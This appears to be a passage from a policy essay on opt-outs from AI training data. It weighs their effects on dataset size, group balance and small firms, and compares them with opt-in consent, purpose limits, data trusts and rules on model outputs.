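Opponents of opt-outs sometimes argue both that one person's data makes no difference and that refusals would damage AI. These claims are compatible only if a great many people refuse, which has not happened so far. BigCode removed very little code after individuals opted out, whereas website owners' restrictions closed off more than a quarter of the text from one large dataset's most actively maintained sources. On that evidence, institutions reduce training data far more than individuals do.

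Which users opt out may matter more than how many do. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's users are over 65, and half of them opt out, compared with a tenth of younger users. Of every 100 users, 10 older and 72 younger ones remain, so the older group's share of the data falls from 20% to about 12%. The developer can restore the balance by counting each remaining older user's messages 1.8 times. This works if the older people who stayed write about similar things to those who left. If the people who opted out were mostly those who wanted to keep an illness private, reweighting cannot replace the missing messages.

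Models do get worse when their training data leaves groups out. CERRE cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a group under-represented in the training data. CERRE also notes that most European languages have much less text available than English, so a Maltese or Estonian model has less data to lose. But these gaps arose from how developers collected data, not from people opting out. Developers rarely publish how many users turn training off, let alone their ages or languages, so the claim that opt-outs skew the data is plausible but unproven. Lawmakers could test it by requiring large developers to report opt-out rates by broad group, although that would mean asking users for more personal data.

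The evidence on small companies is stronger but less specific. A CERRE report, which had support or input from Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among others, collects studies of the GDPR's economic effects. Jian Jia and colleagues found that the monthly number of technology investment deals in the EU fell by about 26% after the law took effect. Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimate that the law cut European technology firms' profits by 2.1%, with larger losses at smaller firms. Another team found that European firms store about 26% less data than comparable firms elsewhere.

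These figures cover the whole GDPR, and the right to object is a small part of it. CERRE itself warns against blaming the GDPR alone for weak investment. Storing less data may also be a benefit, since companies cannot leak or train on data they do not keep. The fixed costs of a training opt-out are a notice, a form and a list to check when assembling each dataset. A chatbot company with user accounts can manage that cheaply. A university laboratory that trains on web pages would find it much harder, because it has no accounts and would have to search billions of documents for each person who opted out.

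In some fields, refusals put real public benefits at risk. CERRE points out that users gain from better translation and diagnostic tools, and that users' and developers' interests often coincide. This supports exceptions for particular uses, such as medical research with proper safeguards. It is not evidence that a general chatbot would serve the public noticeably worse without the chats of people who object, especially while so few people object.

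### Other ways to protect the same interests

The alternatives to an opt-out either change what happens when Ana does nothing or stop relying on her choice altogether.

| Rule | What Ana must do | Does it cover what others reveal about her? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | Refuse | No | Small while few people refuse |
| Opt-in | Nothing, unless she wants to contribute | No | Developers lose most user data |
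| Limits on purposes | Nothing | Yes, for forbidden purposes | She cannot choose otherwise |
| Data trust | Join, then rely on trustees | Only if trustees also consider non-members | Members may disagree with the trustees |
| Rules on outputs | Nothing | Yes | Some harmless answers are lost |

Solove and Hartzog call express consent "far superior" to a notice with a chance to opt out. The most serious practical weakness of an opt-out is that it doesn't protect people who never hear about training, and an opt-in does protect them. But Solove and Hartzog class both as individual control, and an opt-in has most of the same problems. If one in a thousand of a chatbot's 100 million users agreed, the developer would have 100,000 people to learn from. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to estimate a common pattern to within about 0.3 points, if volunteers resemble everyone else.

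The developer would lose much more in volume. At 50,000 tokens each, 100,000 people supply 5 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. An opt-in for web pages would nearly ban training on pages that name people, because a developer cannot find and ask everyone mentioned in a newspaper archive. An opt-in is therefore easier to justify for Ana's chats and friends-only posts than for the newspaper page.

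### Limits that do not depend on consent

Solove would rely mainly on duties that apply regardless of what people choose. According to Schneier (2026), in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, Solove argued in 2026 that the law should hold companies accountable the way it does food and drug companies. His proposals include strict data minimisation, fiduciary duties (obligations to act in the person's interest), and liability for negligent design and for algorithms that cause harm. Ignacio Cofone, whose book Kaminski reviews, similarly wants mandatory rules that do not depend on users' agreement, and liability when harm occurs.

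Barocas and Nissenbaum take medicine as their example. A patient who signs a consent form knows that an ethics board has already ruled out unacceptable experiments, so her signature is not the only safeguard. Similarly, a law on AI training might forbid companies to build models that infer illness from purchases. It would protect Ana even though thousands of other customers had agreed to share their data, and it would also protect people who had never heard of it.

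Such limits are harder to write for general-purpose models, because the same training run supports both uses a legislator would welcome and uses she would ban. Restricting what companies do with the finished model is more practical, but it doesn't address Ana's objection to the training itself. Solove has acknowledged since 2013 that overriding people's choices is paternalistic. A woman who wants to share her pregnancy data with a fertility app would resent a rule that forbids it to protect other women.

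Kaminski's objection concerns who enforces the rules. She notes that the EU's AI Act bans some practices but gives individuals no right to sue, and leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. California's rule on reasonable expectations limits the purposes for which companies can use personal data, and it already applies to some training, but people can do little with it except complain to the agency. If the regulator is passive, strong duties could protect Ana less than a weak right she can enforce herself. Kaminski also suggests that individual rights may help privacy laws survive free speech challenges under the US Constitution.

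### Bargaining as a group

A data trust pools many people's data, or rights over it, under independent trustees who owe the members a legal duty and negotiate with companies on their behalf. One member's 50,000 tokens are worth almost nothing to a developer, but a million members would have 50 billion tokens, as much as each data owner used to train a removable module in the FlexOlmo experiment. A trust could supply its members' text for one such module and require the developer to allow an audit and to delete the module when the contract ended. It could also employ people who understand the terms, which answers much of Solove's point about expertise.

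The trust's bargaining power depends on whether the developer can find similar data elsewhere. A million members out of 100 million users could leave with little effect on a general chatbot, for the same reason that Ana's refusal has little effect. Data from Estonian speakers or patients with a rare disease would be much harder to replace, so collective bargaining is most promising for groups whose data is scarce.

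Viljoen objects that data trusts usually pool individual rights and represent only the people who supply data. A trust of tattoo enthusiasts could negotiate excellent terms for Adam and still sell images that lead the police to Ben. Viljoen also criticises a data trust that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed for a district of Toronto, because it bundled permission to collect data with permission to use it. Viljoen suggests that public bodies such as census offices, libraries or scientific research agencies could manage the data instead. These bodies have long managed information for the public, although Viljoen concedes that none is perfect.

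Mozilla surveyed organisations that were building collective schemes, and almost all respondents suggested that people would trust a group of their peers with their data more than they would trust themselves or the government. Supporters of such schemes can cite this survey, which Viljoen describes, but it shows what the schemes' founders believe and gives little evidence of whether Ana would join.

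### Rules on what models may reveal

A rule against giving out private home addresses protects Ana whether the model learned hers from her chats, her sister's posts or the newspaper. Rules on what models output can also cover guesses. Viljoen gives the example of Amy, who is in early pregnancy. An employer might learn this from her fertility app or infer it with 95% confidence from other women's data, and her interest in keeping it private is the same either way. A rule that bars chatbots from speculating about a named private person's health would address both cases. Amy could not do this by refusing to share her own data, because the inference relies on other women's data.

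Output rules are therefore the best substitute for an opt-out when the concern is exposure and the developer controls access to the model, so that nobody can run it without the rules. They need exceptions, because a rule that protects Ana's medical history might otherwise stop a chatbot from discussing a president's published diagnosis. They also don't help someone who objects to the company using her writing at all.

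Solove proposed combining choice with duties in an article that Schneier (2024) describes in *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation*. He argued that most privacy consent is fictitious, so consent should give companies less power, and organisations that rely on it should have duties that the person cannot waive. Under that approach, if Ana left the training switch on, the chatbot's maker could train on her conversations, but it would still have to remove her telephone number first, and it would be liable if the finished model gave her address to her former colleague.
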